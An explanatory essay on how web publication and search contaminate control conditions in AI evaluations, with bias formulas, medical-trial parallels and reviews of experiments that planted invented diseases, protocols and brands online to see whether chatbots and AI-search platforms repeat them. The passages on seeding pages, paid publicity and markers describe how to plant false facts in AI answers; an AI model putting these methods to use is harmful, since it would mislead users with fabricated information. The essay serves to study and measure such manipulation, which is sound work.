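# How publication and web search contaminate the control conditions of AI evaluations

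## What a control condition is, and when it counts as contaminated

Many evaluations of AI systems measure the effect of some material by comparing how a system answers after exposure to it with how it answers without it. The answers without the material form the control condition, which shows how the system would have answered anyway. Control contamination occurs when the system in the control condition is exposed to the material too, usually because the test, or an article about it, has reached the web, which AI systems learn from and often search.

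A small imaginary experiment has all the parts. A team invents two diseases, dalvenosis and torvenosis, and writes a page on each, alike in length and tone. Each page carries one odd detail: doctors first saw dalvenosis in lighthouse keepers, and torvenosis in piano tuners. A coin toss picks dalvenosis, and its page goes up on a blog. The torvenosis page stays in a drawer. Some months later the team asks a chatbot about each disease a hundred times. Suppose the chatbot treats dalvenosis as a real illness in 60 answers and torvenosis in 20. The result of the experiment is the difference, 40 percentage points. (Diseases of this kind exist outside thought experiments: in early 2024, as Smithsonian Magazine reports, a team put an invented condition called bixonimania on the web through two blog posts and two research reports.)

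The torvenosis page is needed because language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, readily explain things that do not exist. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested six main models on non-existent terms. They made something up in 33.4% of cases when asked what a term meant, and still went wrong in 16.2% when asked outright whether the thing existed. The rates ran from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. These are older open models and the levels may not carry over to current systems, but the large differences between models matter here. A team that had only dalvenosis, and saw 60 out of 100 answers treat it as real, could not tell whether its page had caused this or whether the chatbot it picked often makes things up.

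*User First Intelligence* (Pagadala, 2026), an unreviewed preprint on web analytics, tracks 381 new pages on a telecommunications company's website for 77 days after publication. Because there was no control group, Pagadala makes no causal claim and describes the results only as observed "following" publication.

### The basic terms, and the controls in use

Published material can reach a model in two ways. One is through training data, the text a model learns from before anyone uses it. Much of that text comes from the web, and there is too much of it to read by hand. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, put one common source, Common Crawl, at around 250 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion more added each month. Developers filter this text heavily, so a web page may or may not end up in any given model's training data.

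Test material can also reach a model through web search while the model is answering. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong et al., 2026) describes the usual sequence. The system rewrites the user's question as a search query, a search engine returns candidate pages, a ranking step picks among them, and the model composes an answer from the passages that remain. No training is involved, and the delay can be very short. In one case recorded in the paper, an answer cited a planted page within an hour. Test material causes training contamination when it enters through training data, and search-time contamination when the model retrieves it during the test.

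A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, with a standard for marking the answers, that researchers use to compare models. Some benchmarks already include invented things. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) tested five models on 100 orthodontics questions, 45 of which deliberately named something that does not exist, so any substantive elaboration on it was unsupported.

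In the disease experiment, the dalvenosis questions make up the exposed condition and the torvenosis questions the control condition. The blog page is seeded content: invented material that researchers place where a model may take it up. The lighthouse keepers are a marker, a distinctive detail whose appearance in an answer points back to the page. Controls in AI evaluations come in several forms:

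- Never-published items are questions or invented facts that the researchers keep off the web, as with torvenosis.
- A model with search switched off answers from its training alone, for comparison with the same model when it can search.
- A model with limited search can read the web except for a site that holds the test, or except for anything newer than a chosen date.
- A model trained without the material comes from a developer who took the test items out of the training data first.
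- People working without AI do the same task as people who have it, and their results show how much the AI added.

One study can use several of these. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, ran the same benchmark questions through Perplexity's search agents with search off, with the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face blocked, and with a date limit set one day before the benchmark's release.

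### The definition

Medical researchers met this problem long before anyone tested a chatbot. Magill, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination*, define contamination as the receipt of active intervention by participants in the control arm of a randomised trial. The AI version needs slightly more words, because its controls can be items or models as well as people, and because on the web a report of a test can do much the same work as the test material. Put exactly:

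In a control condition, the design withholds certain material from the person or model answering. A unit of the condition (an item, a run, a model or a person) is contaminated if that material, or a report about it, reaches that person or model before the answer is recorded.

The leak rate, *c*, is the fraction of control units that are contaminated. If a team keeps 20 invented names unpublished and 3 leak into the model, *c* is 0.15.

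The test is exposure, whatever the answer then looks like. Liu and colleagues show why the two have to stay apart. For an invented product, counting from the day a platform first cited one of their posts, 36.4% of answers cited a post but only 4.7% contained one of its markers. A model can have a page in front of it and leave no sign of that in its wording. An innocent-looking answer is therefore weak evidence that a control is clean. (One response to this is the private canary, an unpublished invented item kept with the controls to give a leak away.)

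Exposure can also continue after a page is taken down. Liu and colleagues deleted their articles after eleven days, but some platforms kept citing them for the remaining four days of the experiment. Contamination depends on what reached the model, which may differ from what is on the web today.

Asking about torvenosis shows the model the word "torvenosis". This doesn't count as contamination, because the bare name is part of the measurement in both conditions. If it did count, every control would be contaminated from the start. But a question such as "why do piano tuners get torvenosis?" does count, because it reveals the marker. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* (French, Miles and colleagues, 2021) gives the medical counterpart. If a programme to increase walking includes a pedometer, and the researchers also use pedometers to measure everyone's walking, then the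 control group has received part of the programme.

A question can also prompt the control to look for the material. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* points out that control participants learn of a promising treatment from the trial information, and that some may understandably then try to get it. Similarly, a chatbot with a search tool may look up a word it does not know when someone asks about it.

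Both the definition and *c* treat exposure as yes or no, so a control that met one passing mention counts the same as one that met the whole page. Medical trials that measure contamination mostly make the same simplification. Magill and colleagues reviewed 234 trial reports that discussed contamination, of which only 27 tried to quantify it. Twenty-three of those used a yes-or-no measure, and the median share of contaminated controls was 13%, with the middle half of trials between 5% and 33%. Those controls were people in mental-health trials, so the figure can't be used as an estimate for AI evaluations.

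### Faults that look similar

Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, reduces internal validity to whether the observed effect could have another cause. Control contamination is one way this can happen. Three other faults are easy to confuse with it, and each needs a different fix.

The best-known kind of contamination is ordinary benchmark contamination, in which test items leak and scores tend to rise. Han and colleagues describe its traditional form, in which test questions leak into training data, and add a search-time form, in which the model finds the questions and answers online during the test. Either form can affect a single model's score, with no control involved. Whether a leak is also control contamination depends on the leaked items' role in the experiment. Suppose a benchmark's answers are in a model's training data, and researchers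 compare the model with and without search to see what search adds. The run without search is the control, but the model already has the answers in that run. If the benchmark were only used to rank models on a leaderboard, the same leak would be benchmark contamination but not control contamination.

A badly matched control differs from the exposed condition from the start, even if it is uncontaminated. If the team had called its second disease "purple Tuesday fever", the chatbot would probably have dismissed it as absurd, and the difference between its responses to the two names would have reflected absurdity as well as publication. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions* (2023), for example, tested models on 166 fabricated health claims alongside real fact-checked ones, to show how they respond to claims that are probably absent from their training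 data. Human annotators found 82% of the fabricated claims absurd, so a model that rejects one may be reacting to its absurdity more than to its unfamiliarity. The annotators also found only 71% of the claims unfamiliar, so some may already have been in circulation. That would be a problem of exposure, which better matching would not fix.

Drift is change in the model unrelated to the test, as when a company swaps in a new version or a search index gets its regular update between rounds of questions. Designs that use "before publication" as the control are the most vulnerable to it. Liu and colleagues partly used this design. Before posting anything, they put each invented topic to ten AI-search platforms and required that fewer than 5% give a substantive answer, which with ten platforms means none. They note that a coincidental index update could be mistaken for an effect of their posts.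 A marker such as lighthouse keepers is fairly safe from drift, because a routine update is unlikely to introduce it. Measuring whether a chatbot treats a strange name as real is less safe, since the *PhantomBench* models differed tenfold on a very similar measure. Asking about both diseases on the same day, of the same version, removes most of the problem, because drift should affect both.

### Hard cases

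Suppose the chatbot says that torvenosis was first seen in piano tuners, and the page has never left the drawer. If nothing leaked, this is a lucky guess and does not count as contamination, even if it looks the same. Lucky guesses belong in the control condition because they are part of what the model does without exposure. They should occur about as often for the published name, so the subtraction removes them.

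It is hard to tell whether a control group's result comes from a leak or from chance. A trial of a sexual-health website, *Intervention to Increase Condom Use Among Users of Sexually Transmitted Infection (STI)*, had this problem with human participants. Of the 96 control participants in its final survey, 42 said they recognised images from the site, which they should never have seen. The logs showed that everyone who entered the site used a valid participant number, and the investigators found no evidence that people had shared content. One participant could still have shown the site to another on a screen, but false recognition could also explain all 42 answers.

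Researchers who invent markers can make a lucky guess improbable. If "piano tuners" is one of eight occupations that a model is equally likely to name, a guess will be right one time in eight, whereas a guess at an arbitrary four-digit number will be right one time in ten thousand. Repeating the question helps less than it seems to, because a model that guesses piano tuners once may well do so every time. It also matters who or what invents the marker. *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (2025) used GPT-5.1 to generate fictional experts and concepts, and the researchers confirmed by their own review and a Google Scholar search that none of them existed. That check tests whether a phrase is already in the literature, but it cannot rule out that a similar model might produce the same phrase, which seems a particular risk for phrases that one model has already produced.

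The control is contaminated if the model has read even a single forum post that calls torvenosis a hoax and mentions no symptoms or piano tuners. The post is a report about the withheld material, and it changes the answer. A chatbot that would have described torvenosis as real in 20 answers out of 100 may now do so in none. The new answers would be correct, since torvenosis is not a disease, but the control is meant to show what the model does without exposure, including its mistakes. A leak of this sort can also widen the measured difference, whereas most leaks narrow it.

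Bixonimania, an invented medical condition, was published and so was never a control, but it suggests how answers shift once the truth about an invention is out. Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*, drawing on reporting in Nature, says that Perplexity called it an emerging disease, while ChatGPT said it was probably made up or fringe. ChatGPT's "probably" could come from coverage of the hoax or from the lack of a respectable source, and the answer alone is not enough to tell which.

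In the last case, a model has never seen torvenosis in any form but has read a good deal about how researchers test chatbots with invented diseases, so it may be warier of every odd medical name. This does not count as contamination, because nothing it read was about the withheld material. The closest medical parallel is what French and colleagues call measurement reactivity, the way people change when someone measures them or when they expect to be measured. They list six ways it may bias a trial, and contamination, as with the pedometers, is only one of them. They also stress that such reactions do not bias a trial by themselves. Similarly, general wariness should make a model more doubtful of dalvenosis and torvenosis alike. But it can still spoil an experiment, because a chatbot that dismisses every unfamiliar disease will dismiss both names, leaving no difference to measure even if the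 blog page would have persuaded a less wary model.

The control is contaminated, however, if the model has read a description of this particular test. Suppose the team says in its published protocol that all its invented diseases end in "-venosis" and that each began in some unusual occupation. The word "torvenosis" doesn't appear there, but a model that has read the protocol can recognize torvenosis as one of the team's inventions and make a fair guess at its history, so the protocol in effect describes the withheld material.

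## How a contaminated control distorts the result

Suppose the team repeats the disease experiment on a larger scale. It invents 200 diseases, writes a page about each, publishes 100 of the pages chosen at random, and withholds the rest. The chatbot treats the published diseases as real in 60% of its answers. It would do the same for 5% of its answers about the unpublished diseases if none of their pages had leaked, so the true effect of publication is 55 percentage points. But 20 of the withheld pages have reached the chatbot without the team's knowledge.

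If the chatbot answers about those 20 as it does about the published diseases, the control condition combines 80 diseases at 5% with 20 at 60%, which averages 16%. The team subtracts 16 from 60 and reports an effect of 44 points, a fifth below the true effect of 55 points.

The same sum in symbols covers other cases. Let *p*₁ be the response rate when exposed, *p*₀ the clean control rate, *c* the leak rate and *q* the rate among leaked controls. Then:

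observed difference = *p*₁ − [(1 − *c*)*p*₀ + *cq*]

The term in square brackets is the average over the whole control condition. Multiplying out gives (*p*₁ − *p*₀) − *c*(*q* − *p*₀), which is the true effect minus an error. The error is the leak rate times how far a leak moves a control's answers. When leaked controls answer exactly like exposed ones, *q* equals *p*₁ and the formula simplifies to (1 − *c*)(*p*₁ − *p*₀). A 20% leak then makes the measured effect 20% smaller than the true effect.

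In *Contamination*, Hemming, Taljaard and colleagues (2021) derive the same expression for clinical trials. They extend it to controls that receive only part of a treatment by multiplying the share of contaminated controls by the fraction of the treatment each one received. By this formula, 40 diseases that each half leaked, say through forum posts repeating some of each page, would distort the result as much as 20 that leaked in full.

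### The cost in sample size

A smaller difference is also easier to miss. The sample a study needs grows with the inverse square of the difference it has to detect, so 20% contamination multiplies it by 1/(1 − 0.2)², or 1.56. *Contamination in trials* (Torgerson, 2001) gives very similar figures for a medical trial that needs 116 participants with no contamination, 182 with 20% and 236 with 30%.

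The multiplier of 1.56 is too low for the disease experiment. Hemming and colleagues warn that the rule leaves out the extra variation that leaks add to the control group, which matters only when the effect is large. Here, mixing diseases at 5% with diseases at 60% makes the control group much more variable, and the ordinary formula for comparing two percentages gives a multiplier of about 2.0.

A larger sample does not remove the error either. It makes the team more likely to detect that publication has some effect, but with a million diseases and the same leak rate, the measured difference would still be 44 points.

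### A decline that did not happen

Suppose the team runs the experiment once a year with the same diseases, and more of the control pages leak each time. Suppose also that the chatbot's response to a page it has read never changes.

| Round | Leak rate | Exposed condition | Control condition | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0% | 60% | 5% | 55 points |
| Year 2 | 20% | 60% | 16% | 44 points |
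| Year 3 | 40% | 60% | 27% | 33 points |

The measured effect has fallen by two-fifths, but it is doubtful that this is because developers taught their models to resist planted pages. Greater resistance should have lowered the rate in the exposed condition, which stayed at 60% while the control rate climbed. This pattern is a good reason to look for a leak, though it can't prove one, because a newer model might simply make more things up about names it has never seen. If a study publishes only the differences between conditions, readers can't see this pattern and might well conclude that the models had become more resistant.

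### Leaks that widen the difference

A leaked debunking, like the forum post that called torvenosis a hoax, has the opposite effect. If the chatbot then never treats the disease as real, *q* is 0, the control condition averages 4%, and the measured difference is 56 points instead of the true 55.

An error of one point hardly matters, but it is this small only because the clean control rate was 5%. The error can be largest for the models most prone to invention, because their control rates have the furthest to fall. The chatbot in the original experiment treated an unpublished disease as real in 20 of 100 answers, so the true effect was 40 points. If the chatbot had found a debunking in 20% of those control answers, the team would have measured an effect of 44 points, and if it had found one in all of them, 60 points.

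The two kinds of leak can also offset each other. In the 200-disease experiment, if one in twelve leaked controls had been exposed to the original page and the other eleven to a debunking, *q* would be 5%, the same as the clean rate, and the team would get the right answer by luck.

This differs from medicine, where Hemming and colleagues treat the result of a contaminated trial as a lower bound on the true effect, provided that contamination runs only from the treatment group to the control group and nothing else biases the trial. In their setting, a contaminated control has received some of the treatment and so moves towards the treated group, whereas a control exposed to a debunking moves away from it. A team that knows its controls are contaminated, but not by what, can't safely call its estimate conservative.

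### Dividing by (1 − *c*)

If leaked controls answer like exposed ones, the team can undo the shrinkage by dividing the observed difference by (1 − *c*). In the main example, 44 divided by 0.8 gives 55.

The correction needs an accurate leak rate. If the team believed that 10% of its controls had leaked, it would correct 44 points to about 49. If it believed 30% had leaked, it would get about 63 points, which is impossible because the effect of publication can't exceed the exposed rate of 60%. The team seems more likely to underestimate the leak rate than to overestimate it, since a model can read a page and leave no sign of it in the answer.

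The correction also requires *q* to equal *p*₁, and it makes the estimate less accurate when they differ. In the debunking case, the uncorrected figure of 56 was off by only one point, but dividing it by 0.8 gives 70.

Medical statisticians use a more general version. Sussman and Hayward (2010), in *An IV for the RCT*, recommend instrumental variables, which use the random assignment to estimate the effect of the treatment itself. In the simplest form of this method, the analyst divides the difference in outcomes between the two groups by the difference in the shares that received the treatment. Dividing by (1 − *c*) is the special case in which everyone in the exposed group received it.

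That special case may be rare in AI evaluations, because a published page can go unread. Suppose that the chatbot reads about only half the published diseases and 20% of the controls, and that reading a page still raises the response rate by 55 points. The observed difference is then (0.5 − 0.2) × 55, or 16.5 points. Dividing by 0.8, the share of controls that stayed uncontaminated, gives about 21, while dividing by 0.3, the difference in exposure rates, recovers the 55. To estimate the effect of reading a page, a team therefore has to know the exposure rate in both conditions.

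In *Instrumental variables methods reconcile intention-to-screen effects across pragmatic cancer screening trials*, Angrist and Hull (2023) compared 17 sites in five randomised trials of screening for colorectal cancer. The share of people who followed their assignment varied widely between sites, and so did the estimated effects of being assigned to screening. When they used instrumental variables to adjust for the differences in adherence, the estimated effects of screening were remarkably consistent. Someone comparing the unadjusted results could have mistaken differences in attendance for differences in how well screening works, much as someone comparing the three yearly rounds could conclude that the chatbot had changed.

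The assumption about responses remains. *The Impact of a Mobile Money–Based Intervention on Maternal and Neonatal Health*, a trial in Madagascar, explicitly assumes in its contamination-adjusted analysis that women who did not take up the programme would have behaved like those who did, had they registered. The equivalent assumption in the disease experiment is that a leaked page affects the chatbot in the same way as a published one. This is plausible if the whole page leaked by accident, but much less plausible if the leak was a news story about the test.

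Discarding the leaked controls can also bias the result. Angrist, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Instrumental Variables in Randomized Trials*, explain that comparing people by the treatment they received, rather than the one they were assigned, introduces selection bias. The diseases that leak may be those with the most believable names, which the chatbot would have accepted more often even without the leak. Dropping them would leave a control with only the less believable ones.

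No version of the correction restores lost precision. If the margin of error on the 44 points was 10 points either way, dividing by 0.8 widens it to 12.5 points.

### Randomising whole groups

Clinical researchers try to prevent contamination before they try to correct for it. They usually do this through cluster randomisation, which assigns whole groups, such as clinics or schools, to one condition or the other so that treated people and controls seldom meet. Magill and colleagues reviewed 234 trial reports, 93 of which used this method.

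The BRIGHT trial tested a school programme that encouraged toothbrushing with a lesson and text messages. *Set up and assessment of progression criteria for internal pilots* describes the investigators' choice between randomising whole schools and randomising year groups within a school. Randomising year groups required fewer schools, but control pupils might hear others discussing the messages and look for something similar. The investigators chose year groups for the pilot and kept the option of switching to whole schools for the main trial.

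Randomising groups instead of individuals requires a larger sample because members of a group resemble each other, so each extra member adds less information than an unrelated person would. The sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the group size and ρ is the correlation between members. For groups of 20 with a correlation of only 0.03, the factor is 1.57. In Torgerson's tables, this gives 182 participants, the same number that an individually randomised trial needs to compensate for 20% contamination.

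Torgerson therefore argues that many trials would do better to randomise individuals, accept some contamination and recruit more people. Hemming and colleagues calculate that, with a correlation of 0.05, randomising individuals needs a smaller sample than randomising groups until contamination reaches about 20% for groups of 10, or about 80% for groups of 500. In simulations by Keogh-Brown, Bachmann and colleagues (2007), reported in *Contamination in trials of educational interventions*, individual randomisation was more powerful in most situations despite contamination, and cluster trials could be at least as biased.

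For invented diseases, a group might be all those that share a website or a naming pattern, since one leak could expose them all. The team would publish or withhold each group as a whole. The medical case against grouping is weaker here. Much of it rests on recruitment bias, which arises when people decide whether to join a trial after their clinic already has its assignment. That bias can't arise with invented diseases because they aren't recruited. The other half of the argument, that contamination at least biases the result in a known direction, fails once debunkings are possible.

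This design still needs a larger sample, though, and its groups may still be uneven. Torgerson cites a breast-screening trial with 87 general practices and 50,000 women in which the two arms still differed in social class. A team that randomises only six websites should expect a greater imbalance.

### When every model leaks alike

A common objection is that leaks hardly matter if they affect every model in a comparison. Suppose two models would score 50% and 70% on a benchmark without leaks, and leaked questions add 10 points to each. Their scores of 60% and 80% are both wrong, but the gap is still 20 points and the better model still comes first.

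The best evidence for this is *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026), which compared the scores of 47 public models on original questions from four benchmarks with their scores on paraphrases. A model that has memorised a question should do better on the original wording. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. A second check with newly written questions confirmed an unusual advantage on the original wording in only 3 of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark. In the paper's simulations, the ranking changed much only when contaminated models had an extra advantage of about 16 percentage points, whereas 95% of the observed differences were below 3.5 points.

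The method can detect unequal leaks when they are large. One model that had been deliberately trained on a mathematics benchmark fell 17 places when the paraphrases replaced the originals. But the public models are older open ones, such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, and Xiao and Cheng say their method cannot detect contamination that is the same in every model. The method supports trusting the order of a leaderboard, but it doesn't measure how much all the scores are inflated.

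Equal leakage cancels out of a comparison when it adds the same number of points to every score and no score is near its ceiling. Memorised answers generally don't add the same number of points to every score, because a model gains nothing from memorising the answer to a question it could already answer. For example, suppose that without leakage a model answers 40% of a benchmark's questions correctly with search off and 70% with search on, so search adds 30 points. If half the questions were in its training data, and it gets all of those right either way while its accuracy on the rest is unchanged, it scores 70% with search off and 85% with search on. The measured benefit of search falls to 15 points, even though leakage was identical in both conditions.

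The same amount of leaked test data can also raise some models' scores more than others'. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models of different sizes on text containing from 0 to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Scores barely changed with ten copies or fewer and jumped to the maximum at around 100, and the same number of copies helped larger models more. Further training on fresh text reduced the advantage. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, and the team trained just one model for each combination of size and number of copies, so the exact thresholds probably won't carry over to commercial systems. The results are compatible with the stable leaderboard because, as Tan, Li and Shen (2026) note in *Uncheatable Eval*, overlap with training data affects models unequally, but inflated scores need not change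 the models' order.

The objection matters little in the disease experiment, because the exposed condition is supposed to have the material already and a leak changes only the control. It becomes relevant when a team compares the effect across models, each with its own control. Suppose publication raises belief by 55 points in one chatbot and by 30 in another. If 20% of the controls leak for both, the team measures 44 and 24, which preserves the order but shrinks the gap from 25 points to 20. If half the controls leak for the first chatbot and none for the second, the team measures 27.5 and 30, and the first chatbot wrongly appears harder to persuade than the second.

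Xiao and Cheng also ran into universal leakage. Before turning to paraphrases, they tried to compare models that could have seen a benchmark in training with models too old to have seen it. In a dataset of 12 models and 11 benchmarks, 9 of the benchmarks had no model old enough to serve as a clean control.

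## Experiments that plant invented facts on the web

Researchers who invent their own material avoid the problem Xiao and Cheng had with published benchmarks, because no model can have read about something nobody has written about yet. Between 2024 and 2026, separate teams invented an eye disease, a paperweight company and an engineering protocol, planted information about them on the web, and then asked AI systems about them. The published accounts don't mention a matching invention that was left unpublished as a control, so what each experiment can show depends on whatever other controls it used.

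### Ten AI-search platforms

The largest of these experiments is by Liu and colleagues at Fudan University in China. In April 2026 they published 27 articles on three topics across nine public websites, and put questions about them to ten AI-search platforms every day. The platforms were ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese services, including Doubao and DeepSeek.

The main topic was the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", which the articles claimed reduced cavitation (the formation of bubbles) in fuel tanks by 94.7%. They credited this figure to a numbered white paper from an institute that does not exist. The second topic was the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, to which the articles added an invented report with a figure of 91.3%. The third was an invented split keyboard that supposedly cut wrist pressure by 62.3%. The markers were these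 figures and the names of the institutes and reports.

The control was the platforms' answers before publication. For the protocol and the keyboard, two of the researchers independently checked whether any platform's answers contained even one factual claim about the topic, and they counted unresolved disagreements as claims. Every platform's answers would presumably contain factual claims about the programmer debate, so for that topic they checked for the markers instead. They also searched the ordinary web for the markers.

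This is a strong control for markers but a weaker one for vaguer outcomes, such as whether a platform treats the protocol as real. If each platform had a one-in-five chance of inventing something during the first check, there would still be about a one-in-nine chance that all ten passed. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only citations of their articles and appearances of their markers.

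The paper's list of markers for the protocol includes the protocol's own name, which any question about it would also contain. The name alone evidently didn't count as a marker in the scoring, because the team found no marker in any of 35 answers Perplexity gave about the protocol.

Eight of the ten platforms cited an article about the protocol within seven days. The delay ranged from 24 hours to more than five days, so a team that checked only once, on the second day, would have missed the slower platforms. The two exceptions were DeepSeek, which cited nothing on any topic that week, and Qwen, which cited no article about the protocol during the 15 days of observation but cited articles on both other topics on the first day.

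The highest marker rate for any platform on any of the three topics was 65.7%, or 23 of Doubao's 35 answers about the protocol, counting only from the day the platform first cited an article. Over the full week, across all platforms and topics, 17.5% of the 1,004 answers cited an article and 7.5% contained a marker. No answers contained markers before publication, so the measured effect of publication on their use that week was 7.5 percentage points. Most of that effect came from answers about the protocol. After a platform's first citation, markers appeared in 32.2% of answers about the protocol but only 3.5% of those about the programmer debate. Existing discussion of the debate may have made platforms less likely to use the articles, though Liu and colleagues point out that the topics also differed in other ways, including the kind of question asked.

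### Ten more topics, and one that failed

The team repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including a snack shop, a television show and a photography project, to see whether the result depended on the topic. It published three posts about each topic and asked all ten platforms three questions about it every day for a week. Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% contained a marker. Nine of the ten topics succeeded by a lenient standard, which required at least one citation or marker in a topic's 210 answers. Even the weakest of the nine had markers in 16.7% of its answers.

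The product that failed was an aroma storage box branded Muxi Yige. None of the 210 answers about it cited a post or contained a marker. Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the platforms appeared to have misread or rewritten the name, and so never selected the posts. The box was in the exposed condition, but the platforms seem not to have been exposed to its posts. Liu and colleagues kept it in their average, which is right for measuring the effect of publication. Without it, the marker rate would be 32.0%, which is closer to the rate when platforms can find the posts.

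The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 26.9% to 30.7% for the marker rate. This interval is probably too narrow, because it treats 2,100 answers as independent when they come from the same 30 questions put to the same platforms day after day. The rate ranged from 0% to 56.2% across the ten topics, and treating the topics as the sample gives an interval of roughly 17% to 40%.

The paper's appendix lists the same two marker figures, 2,874 participants and 41,680 images, for both the photography project and an invented theme park. This may be a copying slip. If both sets of posts really carried them, the figures could still be traced to the experiment, but not to one topic's posts.

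### Matched pairs with both halves published

Liu and colleagues also ran a test closer to the dalvenosis and torvenosis design. They wrote five pairs of articles about real but little-visited travel destinations. The two articles in a pair had the same structure, length and timing but made conflicting claims, so each had its own markers. They published one on a site the AI platforms often cited and the other on a site the platforms seldom or never cited.

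In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site was the first to appear in answers. If the site made no difference, that would happen one time in 32. The team then added more posts on the weaker side. That side became visible only after 20 posts in the best case and was still uncited after 40 in the worst.

Both articles were available to the platforms over the same period, so drift, such as an index update, should have affected both. But the team published both articles in every pair, so the test compares two places of publication and can't show what the platforms would have answered with neither article. The two articles also competed for space in the same answers. A platform that had found one may have had less reason to cite the other, in which case the weaker article did worse than it would have alone.

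Another of the team's tests nearly included an unpublished control. The researchers invented six pieces of equipment and published between 1 and 20 articles about each. Total citations rose from 24 for the item with one article to 128 for the item with 20. The researchers call this an association because the topic and date also changed each time the number of articles did. A seventh item with no articles would have taken little extra work. It could not have collected citations, but the answers about it would have shown how readily the platforms describe non-existent equipment when there is no page to read.

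Two further comparisons help separate the articles' effect from drift. The first uses the deletion of the original 27 articles on day 11. If answers return to their earlier state after the deletion, an unrelated update is a less likely explanation for the first change. The reversal was only partial. Citations fell, and those for the programmer debate had stopped by day 12, but Doubao was still citing the deleted protocol articles on day 15, perhaps from stored copies.

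In the second comparison, the team invented an imaging technique, confirmed that ten AI platforms and three search engines had no information on it, and paid a commercial vendor to publicise it. Doubao cited one of the vendor's posts within an hour and repeated its markers. An hour leaves little time for drift, although this was one purchase and one platform.

All these rates come from a single campaign in the spring of 2026. Liu and colleagues expect the exact values to change as platforms update. Most of their topics also faced little competition from existing pages.

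### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented the disease bixonimania to show students how a chatbot could present a condition loosely mentioned on the web as a full-blown disease, she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. In mid-March 2024, her team began posting on the blogging site Medium about the supposed eyelid condition, which they attributed to blue light. Two preprints (papers put online before peer review) followed, both under invented names. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) appeared on 26 April, and *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024) on 6 May.

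Osmanovic Thunström's interview mentions neither a second invented disease that the team kept offline nor answers recorded before the first blog post. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on the Nature report that exposed the hoax in April 2026, doesn't mention them either. As described, the experiment had no control condition, so the case for an effect rests on the content of the answers.

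Some of those answers are weak evidence. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". A chatbot could write that about almost any invented disease, and some probably would, given how often the *PhantomBench* models explained things that do not exist. Google's Gemini attributed the condition to excessive exposure to blue light, which nobody could guess from the name. But Smithsonian magazine notes that some of the questions were about eyelid colour caused by blue light. If Gemini was answering one of those, the detail was already in the question.

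An answer from Perplexity is better evidence. La Nación (2026) reports that the chatbot put the frequency of bixonimania at one person in 90,000, the figure in the first preprint. The team may not have intended this number as a marker, but it works as one because a chatbot is very unlikely to arrive at it by chance. The preprint also places blue light between 500 and 700 nanometres, a range that actually runs from green to red. This mistake could serve as another marker, since an answer that repeated it would be hard to explain without the preprint.

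Osmanovic Thunström also asked a chatbot about symptoms without naming the disease. When she described pink eyelids, it first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and it named bixonimania only after she had ruled out the alternatives and mentioned long hours at a screen. Because she had not supplied the name, its appearance in the answer was evidence that the chatbot had drawn on the planted text. A chatbot would almost certainly never have named an invented disease that was unpublished, so the lack of such a control matters little here. It matters much more for the questions that named the disease, since a chatbot could answer those just by accepting that the disease existed.

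The second preprint cannot have influenced answers given in April, and the first was online only for the last few days of that month, so the April answers probably drew mostly on the blog posts. The posts probably reached the chatbots through web search, since developers need months to train and release a model, and a post from March is very unlikely to have been in the training data of a chatbot in use in April. Osmanovic Thunström chose her method with training data in mind, specifically Common Crawl. To test whether the invented facts reached a model through its training data, the team would have needed to question a later model with its search switched off.

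It is unclear how much of the preprints' text the chatbots received. The preprints are famous for their jokes, and the first one states that "this entire paper is made up". However, that sentence is in the results section, and the abstract presents the disease without any such warning. A model that treated bixonimania as real may therefore have ignored the admission, or it may never have received it because the search system passed along only the abstract.

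The planted content also spread beyond the team's control. Other researchers cited the invented work in a peer-reviewed journal and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made the chatbots treat it as more credible. Later answers may reflect both the team's posts and what other people wrote because of them. Comparing bixonimania with a second invented disease that was never published could have shown the size of the combined effect, but not how much came from each source.

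### An invented paperweight company

*I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* (Makosiewicz, 2025) describes a two-month test using an invented brand called Xarumei. Makosiewicz works for Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, and the article recommends an Ahrefs product that tracks how AI systems mention brands. Ahrefs therefore has a commercial interest in the finding that brands are at risk.

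Makosiewicz built a website for Xarumei, a maker of luxury paperweights, and asked eight AI products 56 questions about the brand. He then published four sources at once: an official FAQ on the brand's website, a blog post, a Reddit discussion and a supposed investigation on Medium. The last three were false and contradicted one another. He then asked the same questions again.

The first round of answers served as the control, but search engines had already listed the website for a couple of weeks by then. The round therefore could not be a control for the brand as a whole, and could at most show what the four additions changed. Claude said throughout that the brand did not exist and never invented details about it. This is no evidence that it would have resisted the false stories, because it never read the website or any of the planted pages.

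The contradictions between the false sources were useful because they helped show which source an answer came from. The Reddit post named the founder as Robert Martinez of Seattle, while the Medium article named Jennifer Lawson of Portland. Gemini expressed doubt in the first round that Xarumei existed, but in the second it named Lawson and Portland. These details trace the change to the Medium article, just as Liu and colleagues' markers trace answers to their posts.

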